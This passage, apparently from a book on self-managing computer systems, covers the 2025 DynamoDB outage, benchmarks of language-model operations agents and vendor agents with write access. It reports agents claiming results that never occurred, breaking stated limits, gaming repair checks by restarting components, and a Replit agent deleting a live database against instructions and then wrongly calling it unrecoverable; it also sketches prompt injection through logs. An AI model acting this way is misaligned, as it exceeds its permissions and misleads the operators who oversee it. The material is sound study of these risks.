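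AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two parts of this software. A planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and the share of traffic each should receive. Three enactors in different availability zones each pick up the latest plan and write it into Route 53, AWS's DNS service, so updates continue if one enactor fails.

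Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained more of the design in a talk that Kazuya published as an automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan becomes its own set of DNS records, and the name that customers use points to the current set. To change plans, an enactor builds the new set and points the name to it. Old sets accumulate, so after applying a plan, an enactor deletes sets that are many generations older than that plan. A lock allows only one enactor at a time to update an address, and an enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again.

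Just before the outage, one enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, and each wait put it further behind. The table shows what happened next to DynamoDB's main address in the region. The plan numbers are illustrative, in the style of those Howard used:

| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in force | Works on the same plan | 109 |
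| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies newer plans as they appear, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Still waits | Starts the clean-up of plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Continues the clean-up | 110 |
| 5 | Moves on | Deletes plan 110 | None |

Each step makes sense by itself. The slow enactor checked its plan only once, at the start, and by step 4 the result was out of date. The fast enactor correctly identified plan 110 as very old. The designers had allowed for an older plan briefly replacing a newer one, since the next update would correct it, but they had not expected the older plan to be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

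At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, all the addresses behind DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, disappeared. The enactors were still running and should have restored the addresses with the next plan. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that staff could go back to it, and there was no longer a plan to point to. The software couldn't handle this. Because saving the pointer and applying the new plan had to succeed together, every update failed.

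Hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, Howard said, but staff missed it among the others. By 12:38 a.m. they had identified the DNS records as the problem. Many of their repair tools relied on the enactors, so they fixed some of the tools first, then restored the addresses by hand at 2:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their systems discarded the empty answers they had stored.

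Outside engineers soon reproduced the race with model checkers, programs that try every possible order of steps. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modeled one planner and two enactors. In the failure found, the fast enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, the slow one applies plan 3, and the fast one then resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. The fault disappeared when Younas made the check, the update and the clean-up a single uninterruptible step. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reaches the same result and states the broken rule as "never delete the active plan". It adds that designers split such work up because one long step makes every other enactor wait for the slowest part.

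Both models simplify the system, and their makers had not seen its code. Howard's team later built its own model and found that the original design had been correct. Over the years, the running code had come to differ from that design in small details, so a model made at the beginning might not have prevented the outage.

### Twelve more hours

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m. InfoQ (2025) reported that the disruption affected most AWS services in the region. Amazon Prime Video, Amazon Music and the messaging app Signal were among the services affected, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

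Much of the delay came from other automatic systems trying to recover. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. During the outage, leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS would not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the software tried to renew leases across the whole region. With so many to process, renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue.

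AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles what happened to the search server in the worked example. The original fault was gone, but the managers were fully occupied with work that produced no result. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation, so they proceeded carefully. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

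New virtual machines could now start, but another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver, so many started without a working connection. AWS's load-balancing service, which tests its machines and removes any that fail, was testing new machines before their network settings arrived. As a result, healthy machines alternated between failing and passing. These repeated changes overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays caused the service to take whole zones out of use for some customers. This left the remaining machines with more traffic than they could handle.

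Removing a machine that fails its test is normally right, but here it led to the kind of overload that Isard had warned about at Microsoft. AWS's engineers ended the problem at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal of zones, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m.

Other services got stuck halfway through a repair. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose access credentials have expired. With no new machines available, some customers' systems waited for replacements that could not start. Staff stopped the queue of repairs from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not finish restoring these systems until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

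### Slowing automation down and switching it off

After the 2011 outage, AWS added spare capacity and made its storage servers wait longer between searches and try to reconnect with their old partners before looking for new ones. After the 2025 outage, it promised to limit incoming work in the network-settings system according to queue length. Such limits need to be set carefully, because some that engineers improvised in 2011 were so coarse that they held back the requests needed for recovery. The slow enactor fell so far behind in 2025 because it waited after failed attempts, which is the behavior that would have calmed the storage servers in 2011.

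AWS said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect DNS plans, but it did not publish the details. As part of each update, an enactor already confirms that it still holds the lock. If it had also confirmed in the same step that its plan was still newer than the one in force, it probably would not have applied plan 110.

Limits on how much may change at once can work even when nobody foresaw the particular bug. Google decided that its cluster software would reject any request to stop programs in several locations together, regardless of which program sent it. AWS is limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can lose when failed tests take a zone out of use. Such limits resemble the check on implausible goals that Kephart and Chess proposed in 2003. When machines really are broken, however, the limits keep some of them in service for longer.

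In all three outages people also had to turn off some automation, and how safe that is depends on how long the rest of the system can run without it. AWS had disabled DynamoDB's address updates in every region by 5:38 a.m. on 20 October, before anyone knew exactly how the race condition worked, and had them running everywhere again by 28 October. It could wait that long because DynamoDB's staff add capacity weeks or months before they need it. Google's network could run for only minutes without its controllers. Google promised to make the network run longer without them and to have the controllers store their configuration, which it expected to cut recovery time by a factor of ten.

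Howard also said that DynamoDB's engineers had not decided whether to send routine address changes through a slower channel. Most new address plans were for such changes, which could safely take hours. If those had gone through a slower channel, there would have been fewer plans, and the race might never have occurred. But the fast channel would then carry only emergency changes, and staff might not discover that it had stopped working until they needed it.

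## Language models tested as managers of computer systems, 2023 to 2026

The software behind these outages followed rules that engineers had written in advance, like most self-managing systems since 2001. A language model can also use text written for people, such as log messages, manuals and instructions in ordinary language.

Suppose the shop's database logs "sorry, too many clients already". One of IBM's early managers could act on this message only if somebody had stored it with its cause and remedy. The message probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with administrators' advice, so the model can suggest raising the connection limit or looking for a program that leaves connections open. It can also accept a goal such as "keep the checkout fast during the sale", though somebody still has to decide what counts as fast.

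Engineers can use the model in two ways. In one design, the model handles the analysis and planning stages of the MAPE-K loop, and ordinary code does the rest. On the shop's website, a program would collect the readings and put them into the model's prompt. The model would choose a change from a list, and the program would check the choice before carrying it out. In the other design, an agent with a goal and a set of tools runs the whole loop, choosing which readings to take, what to change and when to stop. Engineers can inspect the first design more easily because each stage leaves a separate record. An agent can investigate something nobody planned for, such as an odd line in a log that the fixed readings leave out.

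In 2023, Nascimento and colleagues had language models analyse a system and plan changes, and Sarda used them to reconfigure faulty services, according to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*.

### A test of the 2003 vision

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), from Microsoft and Nanjing University, ran the first direct test of Kephart and Chess's proposal. Their paper, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, takes its main title from the 2003 article. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023, as a manager of Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop. Sock Shop is made up of microservices, small separate programs for jobs such as showing the front page, searching the catalogue and taking payment.

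As in the 2003 proposal, each service has its own manager. A language model plans and writes commands, and ordinary code runs them and returns the output. If the goal is still unmet, the model tries again. A group manager, also a language model, handles goals that involve several services. In one run it had to bring the combined delay of the front page and the catalogue below 400 milliseconds. It measured about 400 for the front page and 700 for the catalogue, told each service's manager to get below 200, and collected their reports. Chess and colleagues had warned in their account of Unity that there might be no automatic way to break a high-level goal into smaller ones. The group manager halved the target, which works only if both services can reach 200.

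Zhang and colleagues defined five levels of autonomy, which rank tasks by difficulty. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the agents succeeded:

| Level | What the agent has to do | Example | One agent | With a group manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a specific instruction | Run three copies of the catalogue | 100% | Not tested |
| 2 | Plan the steps of a defined task | Bring the catalogue's delay below 300 milliseconds | 87% | 58% |
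| 3 | Notice a problem unprompted | Recognise that the catalogue is missing a target | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | Find the cause | Work out that the catalogue's program is broken | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Repair it | Restore a working version | 25% | 42% |

For the top three levels, the researchers used up all the catalogue's processor time, steadily increased its traffic, or replaced it with a broken version. They gave the agents targets for availability, processor and memory use, and delay. Two of the researchers judged the results by reading the agents' conversations.

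These percentages come from few cases. One agent's 25% is three repairs in 12 attempts, and the group manager's 42% is eight in 19. With the manager, the fault was gone by the end of six of the nine runs. Those six included every run with a broken program or a busy processor, but the fault remained in every run with rising traffic. In two runs, the agents restored the broken catalogue without correctly identifying what was wrong.

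Some failures came from poor judgement about the system. One agent was asked to bring the catalogue service's processor use below 30% of its limit. It lowered the limit, which raises the percentage, and left the service unable to run. Other failures came from the model itself. In four cases it compared two numbers incorrectly, and in three it wrote a repair but never applied it.

The paper's abstract describes "significant progress towards achieving Level 3 autonomy", while its conclusion states that the system achieves Level 3. The abstract's wording fits the results better, because a single agent misjudged whether the service was meeting its targets in seven of 27 checks. The study also left out self-configuration and self-protection, two of the three properties that Kephart found neglected in 2011.

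People still had to supply some knowledge about the service. Kubernetes finds programs by their labels, which each team chooses, so general knowledge of Kubernetes wasn't enough to find them. The agents tended to search for "app=catalogue", whereas Sock Shop uses "name=catalogue". They could correct this after several failed commands, but the failures disrupted their work, so Zhang and colleagues put the right label and similar facts into the prompt.

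In a follow-up, *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the hints about Sock Shop, so agents had to find out such facts for themselves. OpenAI's o1 set exploration tasks of increasing difficulty, and GPT-4o carried them out (both models date from 2024). After each success, o1 recorded what the agents had learned, such as a working command or the correct label, and the system tested the entry before keeping it.

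The agents explored in five rounds of three tasks, and the researchers repeated this process three times. Each repetition took less than half an hour and cost under $10. The agents always learned basic Kubernetes commands first, but in two of the three repetitions they struggled to learn how to query the monitoring system for delays. In the repetition that the researchers followed up, what the agents had learned helped them with separate maintenance tasks, mostly after the early rounds. The agents could only observe the system, which kept the exploration safe but meant they could not learn how the service responds to a change. Yu and colleagues suggested letting them make changes in a separate test environment where one is available.

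### Two designs compared at Karlsruhe

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Kara, Mate and colleagues, compared handing a language model the whole loop with handing it only part. Neither Sock Shop study shows which is better. The 2026 comparison, done at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used two simulated systems.

The first is a wireless sensor network. The manager sets each sensor's transmission strength and how the sensor divides its messages between routes. Stronger signals reduce message loss but use more energy. In the second, malware spreads through a network of computers, and the manager can cut links to contain it or restore them later. Cutting links protects the computers but leaves them less connected.

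The researchers used three small models: Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Ministral 3 (8 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the embedded design, one prompt asks whether a change is needed and a second asks for a list of changes. In the agent design, the model has five tools, which let it read the current state, compute the measures of success, look up its recent actions, make a change or do nothing. Gemma could not use tools, so it was tested only in the embedded design. In both designs, ordinary code rejects invalid changes, such as a transmission power above the maximum or a cut that would isolate a computer. For comparison, the researchers also tested hand-written expert rules, random changes and no changes. They ran every set-up ten times.

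No approach was best on both measures in either system. In the sensor network, the Qwen agent lost fewer messages than the expert rules (6.5% versus 11.4%) but used more energy (20.6 units versus 18.4). In the malware test, the agent kept more computers healthy than the rules did (about 90% versus 81%) but preserved fewer of the network's possible connections (80% versus 89%).

Whether the agent did better therefore depends on what the owner values. Let *w* be the energy that the owner would spend to avoid losing one more message in a hundred. The agent saves 4.9 messages in a hundred and uses 2.2 more units, so it is the better choice if

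4.9*w* > 2.2

which means that *w* must be above about 0.45. Kara and colleagues set no such weight. IBM's researchers had proposed utility functions for exactly this kind of choice, and a language model needs one as much as any other manager does. The rules were also easy to beat on lost messages, because they lost more than every other approach, including random changes.

The models were much slower than the rules and often proposed changes that the system didn't allow:

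| | Expert rules | Model inside the loop | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per decision, all models | 2 milliseconds | 1–9 seconds | 11–45 seconds |
| Changes rejected, sensor network (Qwen) | 0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Changes rejected, malware (Qwen) | 0% | 43.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the rejected changes broke a limit that the researchers had stated. In the sensor network, 60% of Gemma's proposals were invalid, and all of them would have raised a transmitter's power above its maximum. In the malware test, the models kept trying to cut links that a computer needed to stay connected. The Qwen agent made about one valid change every ten steps, while the rules made more than nine per step. The agent's network still ended up with fewer connections than the rules' network, probably because the agent rarely restored a link after cutting it.

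Agents may break more limits because they see the limits only once, in the descriptions of their tools, and then read more and more other text. Kara and colleagues suggest showing the limit beside each reading, such as "12/15", and returning rejected changes with an explanation so the model can try again. They have not tested either remedy.

They conclude that a language model can be used when no expert rules exist but should not replace good ones. They also see an advantage in not having to consult an expert first. That advantage is clearer for the agent than for the embedded design, whose prompts contained examples taken from runs of the expert rules.

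Results from models this small cannot show how often a frontier model, one of the most capable available, would break a stated limit, or how well it would balance energy use against lost messages. Even among the three small models, the share of valid changes depended more on the model family than on the design. The agent's extra delay is more likely to occur with frontier models too, because an agent calls its model several times per decision, whichever model it uses.

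### Breaking a system on purpose

Results are hard to compare when each study builds its own test. In the 2000s, attempts to create benchmarks for self-healing stalled, partly because nobody had a representative set of faults. Two benchmarks for operations agents appeared in 2025, AIOpsLab from Microsoft Research and ITBench from IBM. Both run a real application and introduce faults into it.

According to *RIVA* (2026), AIOpsLab starts a group of cloud services, sends them simulated traffic, injects a fault and records the resulting measurements. Its applications include a social network and a hotel booking site. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds*, which introduced the prototype, used chaos engineering, which means deliberately disturbing a running system to see how it responds.

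The scoring is harder to get right. AIOpsLab divides an incident into four separate tasks: detecting a fault, locating it, classifying its cause, and repairing it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* that real incidents are a single process in which early evidence shapes later actions. They also found that agents often gave a correct diagnosis but were marked wrong because their wording didn't match the stored label. ITBench compares a diagnosis with a map of how the failure spread between components, but someone has to draw that map for every fault.

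*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for repairs, AIOpsLab requires every service to be running afterwards and ITBench requires the alert to clear. Neither condition proves that the agent removed the fault. Clark and colleagues report that a program that only keeps restarting components can pass eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. An administrator might accept that result, but the score would then measure the value of restarting and show little about the agent.

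Another difficulty is that chaos tools often produce a symptom without an underlying defect. If a tool is using up a server's processor, an agent can add servers, but only stopping the tool fixes the problem. Clark and colleagues therefore inject defects that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong network port. They have a language model grade each diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it reaches. A diagnosis needs about seven of the nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's grades agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time.

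### Undoing a failed repair

An agent that changes a system while investigating it can turn a small failure into a large one. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a system in which several agents detect, diagnose and repair failures, and another agent undoes changes. After an attempted repair, the system checks whether the alerts have cleared, the services are healthy and requests succeed. If the attempt made things worse, the undo agent reverses it before the next attempt starts. Chen et al. call this rule transactional no-regression.

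Suppose 20% of the shop's checkouts are failing. The agent shortens a timeout, and failures rise to 35%. It restores the old timeout, which brings failures back to 20%, and then raises the database's connection limit, which fixes the problem. If the agent had not restored the timeout, it would have made its second attempt on a system with two faults, including one it had caused.

Undoing also makes it reasonable to keep trying. If each attempt had an even chance of success, independent of the others, then three attempts would succeed with probability

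1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

In practice the gain is smaller, because a wrong diagnosis can make all three fail. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench. In SREGym's tests it had the highest repair rate of any agent, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undoing and retrying. It averaged 3.8 attempts per problem when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when the diagnosis was right.

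The rule protects a service only as far as its checks can detect damage and the agent's actions can be reversed. An agent can restore a timeout but not a customer's order that it deleted without a backup. The shop also loses sales while failures stand at 35%. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likens the rule to the rollbacks that cloud platforms already use, and finds that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

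### Unfamiliar faults, many faults and unfinished repairs

By May 2026, agents could handle most of the problems in the 2025 benchmarks. The agent STRATUS, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83% of those that Clark and colleagues copied into SREGym. Across all 90 problems in SREGym, its repair rate was 78.5% with Sonnet but only 40.4% with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lacked. This table shows how often they both diagnosed and repaired a failure, with no unrelated disturbances in the system:

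| Agent and model | Problems from the older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

One new problem made a disk return occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. Other new problems were metastable failures, including one in which programs gave up on each request after 50 milliseconds and repeated it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time then started a self-sustaining flood of repeated requests. The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the shortage that together caused the collapse.

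Clark and colleagues also added harmless disturbances, such as a component that crashes and recovers by itself. Every agent's diagnoses became less accurate, because the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. Repairs were affected less than diagnoses. Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents repaired 22% to 62% of failures, either by applying a standard remedy for the symptom or by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else.

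Incidents in a live service can also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, so around six were active at a time. Each fault lasted four to 12 minutes and the agent ran every two minutes, so it had two to six chances at each fault. The agent earned a third of a point for linking a fault to the right alerts, another third for also naming the right component and cause, and the last third for also repairing the fault in time.

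The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used a conventional rule engine to group the alerts and called the language model once in each two-minute round. A set of fixed rules without a language model came second with 33.5, ahead of Claude Code and Codex. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. As the faults accumulated, the agents wrote many more incident reports but took only slightly more action. In one case Claude Code identified the faulty service but tried three wrong remedies before the right one, by which time it was too late.

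Some agents did harm, and one combination of method and model left customers with 50% more failed or slow requests than if it had done nothing. But Tian and colleagues tested only two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and deliberately introduced more faults than would occur in a typical hour. One agent's score rose from 25.4 to 38.9 with five faults in a run, although other conditions differed too.

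Fu and colleagues tested stronger models in October 2026. They built a benchmark of 20 repair tasks on three applications, which were an online shop, a business management program and a workplace chat service with 45 component services. An agent has an hour to complete each task. After it says it has finished, traffic continues for three minutes while the benchmark measures errors and delays. The benchmark also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has preserved the data and changed only what the task allowed.

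The highest pass rate for any model, at any setting for how long it reasons, was 64.3%. Averaged over all these settings, the pass rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. Longer reasoning helped little. For the eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

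Agents often found it easier to identify the repair than to complete the recovery safely. They typically took their first correct action within three and a half minutes, and in 55% of attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a queue was still draining or duplicate records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, sometimes by continuing to adjust a system it had already fixed. One recurring mistake was to set a connection limit correctly and then raise it above the permitted maximum.

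A thermostat or a Kubernetes controller runs continuously, so it does not risk stopping before a problem is fixed. An agent that treats a repair as a task with an end lacks this protection unless something else keeps monitoring the service.

In DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. A high diagnosis score is therefore poor evidence that an agent should be allowed to make repairs. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) proposes increasing an agent's authority only when tests at that level of authority show that services recover and side effects are acceptable.

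### The field's response

Researchers who had worked on self-managing systems for two decades were slow to take up language models. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* found little relevant work in the field's own conferences and journals, and had to draw on neighbouring fields such as software engineering and robotics. Its research roadmap proposes many small uses for the models within the MAPE-K loop. For example, they could turn untidy logs into structured data, fill in missing readings, or play several specialists who review a plan from different angles.

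The roadmap gives equal weight to the people who supervise the loop. A model could infer users' preferences from their comments, explain a decision in ordinary language, or show the likely effects of a change so that someone can correct it before it is made. Language models give researchers a practical reason to study again how people interact with autonomic systems, a subject Kephart had found neglected. But a fluent explanation may be wrong. In the Sock Shop study, agents sometimes reported results that had not occurred, and these reports led the group manager to assign the wrong tasks.

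Parashar went further in 2025 and called for "rebooting" autonomic computing. He wants researchers to bring in AI and to measure the uncertainty in the results. In an emergency, he argues, a manager should look for an answer "good enough" to support a decision by the deadline, instead of the best possible one. For a flood forecast due in an hour, that might mean running a coarser weather model on the computers available now. His article reports no experiments.

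A manager for that forecast could easily wait the 45 seconds that the slowest agents at Karlsruhe typically needed for a decision, but IBM's power manager, which adjusted a processor every 64 milliseconds, could not. For fast control loops, Kara and colleagues propose having a language model write the rules or code in advance and letting a conventional manager run them. Decisions would then take milliseconds again, and engineers could test the rules before using them. The roadmap similarly suggests that language models could translate plain descriptions into the formal models that control theory requires.

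## AI agents running live services, 2025 and 2026

Companies began giving live incidents to AI agents while even the agents with the best benchmark scores were far from reliable. Alex Palcuie described his experience with this work in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in 2026. He works at Anthropic, where he keeps its Claude models available to customers, and he used to do similar work at Google. Since January 2026 he has often turned to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards. But when people ask him whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he says no and points out that his team is still hiring.

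### Good with logs, worse with causes

Palcuie describes incident work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, fairly close to the MAPE-K loop. He calls Claude "superhuman" at observing. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's servers, and a company-wide file describes where the data is.

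Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude examined some of the failing requests and found that the fault appeared when a request held exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, all of which had started that night. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same e-mail pattern, of which 3,800 had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. None of the queries was difficult, but Claude kept looking after it had found an adequate explanation for the errors. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the programmers and stopped there.

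Interpreting the evidence went worse. While a language model writes a reply, its servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text they have already processed. Suppose a conversation has reached 9,500 words and the customer adds 500. With the cache, the servers process only the 500 new words. If they lose the cache, they must process all 10,000, which is 20 times as much work from the same customer.

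On Palcuie's graphs, this kind of outage looks like a surge in demand, because requests roughly double when errors appear. Every time he showed Claude such a graph, it diagnosed a lack of capacity and recommended more servers. The lost cache had caused the extra requests, so the right response was to find out what had happened to it. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He can add a note to its instructions, but the note covers only this kind of outage, and he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others. Agents in the SREGym tests made a similar mistake, tending to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause.

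Palcuie found the same weakness in the reports that engineers write after an incident. Claude assembles the timeline well, which spares people a tedious job, but it names a single root cause when there were several. It also can't determine why, for instance, nobody had tested the backup database. Palcuie's team now tells Claude to mark anything uncertain, and a report becomes official only after people have resolved every mark. He has seen unchecked reports spread through a company and mislead people, and a later agent may treat them as fact.

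Palcuie also worries that engineers will lose their skills, as Bainbridge worried about plant operators in 1983. Senior engineers learned by working through outages themselves, and junior engineers learn on easy incidents, which are the first an agent can take over. He adds that a small team woken at night has a strong reason to fix the underlying fault, and that this reason weakens if an agent deals with the symptoms. But one of his newer colleagues, not yet trained for incident duty, used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. The colleague got the answer sooner, but probably learned less about finding the next one without help.

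### What the agents may do alone

Until August 2026, AWS's DevOps Agent could investigate incidents but not fix them. AWS says the agent's tools could not change anything in a customer's account, though it could open tickets and support cases. According to AWS's *What's new* page, customers have been able to let the agent make changes since 25 August, but this ability is off by default.

Takayama tried the feature that week and explains how AWS limits it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). The customer gives the agent a role that sets the upper limit on what it can do. AWS's ready-made role allows almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. But when an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation and that target only. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains.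 The agent refuses some actions even if the role allows them and the operator approves, including deleting a database table or loosening the limits on its own permissions. Anyone who wants to delete something must use their own credentials.

Takayama tested two faults. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent planned to restore the rule but could not, because the operation was not on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked a button, and the application recovered.

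Microsoft gives customers more freedom with its Azure SRE Agent. *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. Read-only commands run without approval in either mode. The agent can use any command in Azure's command-line tool, and an administrator can lend it temporary permissions if its own are insufficient. The administrator's name then appears in the result.

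By default, a new agent starts in Review mode, which Microsoft recommends for incidents in live systems. But a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting overrides the agent's. A customer who changes neither setting may therefore wrongly believe that the agent needs approval before it acts. Review mode also covers only changes to Azure's infrastructure, so the agent can still send an e-mail without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule.

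Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds they always approve. As with IBM's staged handover, those weeks may not include the rare cases that the agent gets wrong.

Write access also increases the risk from prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. A customer of the shop could type a command into the delivery-address field, which might end up in a log that the agent reads during an incident. AWS listed the agent's inability to change anything as its first safeguard against this. AWS customers who let the agent make changes depend more on the approval step and the narrow credentials. Kephart and Chess had foreseen attackers persuading autonomic elements with false information, though they expected it to happen in negotiations.

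### What vendors offered in December 2026

AWS had renamed its product AWS Ops Agent by its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The agent still requires approval for every change. According to AWS, it proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for reversing the operation, and afterwards checks that the problem is gone.

Other products at the conference aimed to reduce the waiting. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird puts its agent in charge of the whole response and brings people in when their judgement is needed. NeuBird's president said it could prepare and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", including the customer's approvals. That is hard to believe if a person is supposed to read the patch first. The video arm of Stevens's outlet was a paid media partner of the conference.

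AWS has released a preview of Greenlight, a service that addresses the same complaint. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers write rules for an agent and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. A proof covers every case, not just the ones somebody tested, but it can't show that the rules are complete. If the shop forbids its agent to delete the orders database but not to empty it, the agent could erase every order without breaking a rule.

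The published time savings are weak evidence because each comes from a single incident that the vendor chose to publicise, and the time people would have taken without the agent is an estimate. AWS quotes a 77% reduction at Western Governors University, where staff resolved one incident in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, reports a reduction of roughly 75% for an investigation that took 20 to 30 minutes instead of one to two hours, though those ranges allow anything from 50% to 83%.

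### One alert, step by step

Suppose a clean-up script at the shop deletes the network route that its servers use to reach the payment provider. The table follows the repair under AWS's rules, with a final step that resembles Anthropic's practice:

| Step | What happens | Permission needed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm fires because more than 2% of payments have failed for five minutes | Reading measurements | Nothing has changed |
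| Diagnosis | The agent reads logs, recent changes and network settings, and finds that the route is missing | Reading logs and settings | Nothing has changed, but the agent may have copied private data into its summary |
| Proposal | The agent names the operation, the routing table it affects and the way to reverse it | Posting to the team | Yes, an engineer can reject or revise it |
| Approval | The engineer on duty checks the proposal and approves it | The right to approve changes | Only until the change runs |
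| Repair | The agent adds the route | Temporary write access for this operation | Yes, by removing the route |
| Verification | The agent confirms that payments succeed | Reading measurements | Nothing has changed |
| Release | The agent drafts a correction to the script, and an engineer merges and releases it | Write access to the code for the draft, and a person's right to merge | Yes, but not whatever the new script did in the meantime |

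Reading logs can expose personal information, a risk this table does not show, because AWS says that its agent does not filter such information out of its summaries. If a log contains customers' addresses, the agent may post them to a channel that the whole team can read, and that disclosure cannot be undone. A person may also have to reverse the repair, because the agent will not delete resources and AWS might count a route as a resource.

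Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the team that looks after the company's software-building and testing systems has Claude read every alert. Claude applies written criteria to decide whether to wake someone or let the alert wait until morning. This decision needs no write access, but if Claude wrongly lets an alert wait, the hours lost to an overnight outage can't be recovered.

Claude then investigates, with several agents following different leads in parallel. Anthropic says the first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and the fastest ones identify the cause within four minutes. These figures, from an article promoting the product, measure how quickly Claude produces an analysis, not how often the analysis is right. According to the same article, Claude doesn't always get it right the first time.

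People still make many of the changes. In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature flag that morning, a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release. The engineer on duty asked a colleague to turn the flag off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the fix had worked. When a repair needs new code, Claude often drafts it, and a person has to approve it before it is added to the main program.

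Releasing the code is more automatic. The engineer who built the system also has a separate agent that works with his permissions. It sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems, and raises or lowers that share by itself, which limits how many people a bad release affects. But an agent with an engineer's permissions can usually do far more than the task requires, and that contributed to the best-known accidents.

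### Three deletions

In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, and he posted his exchanges with it online. After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback feature.

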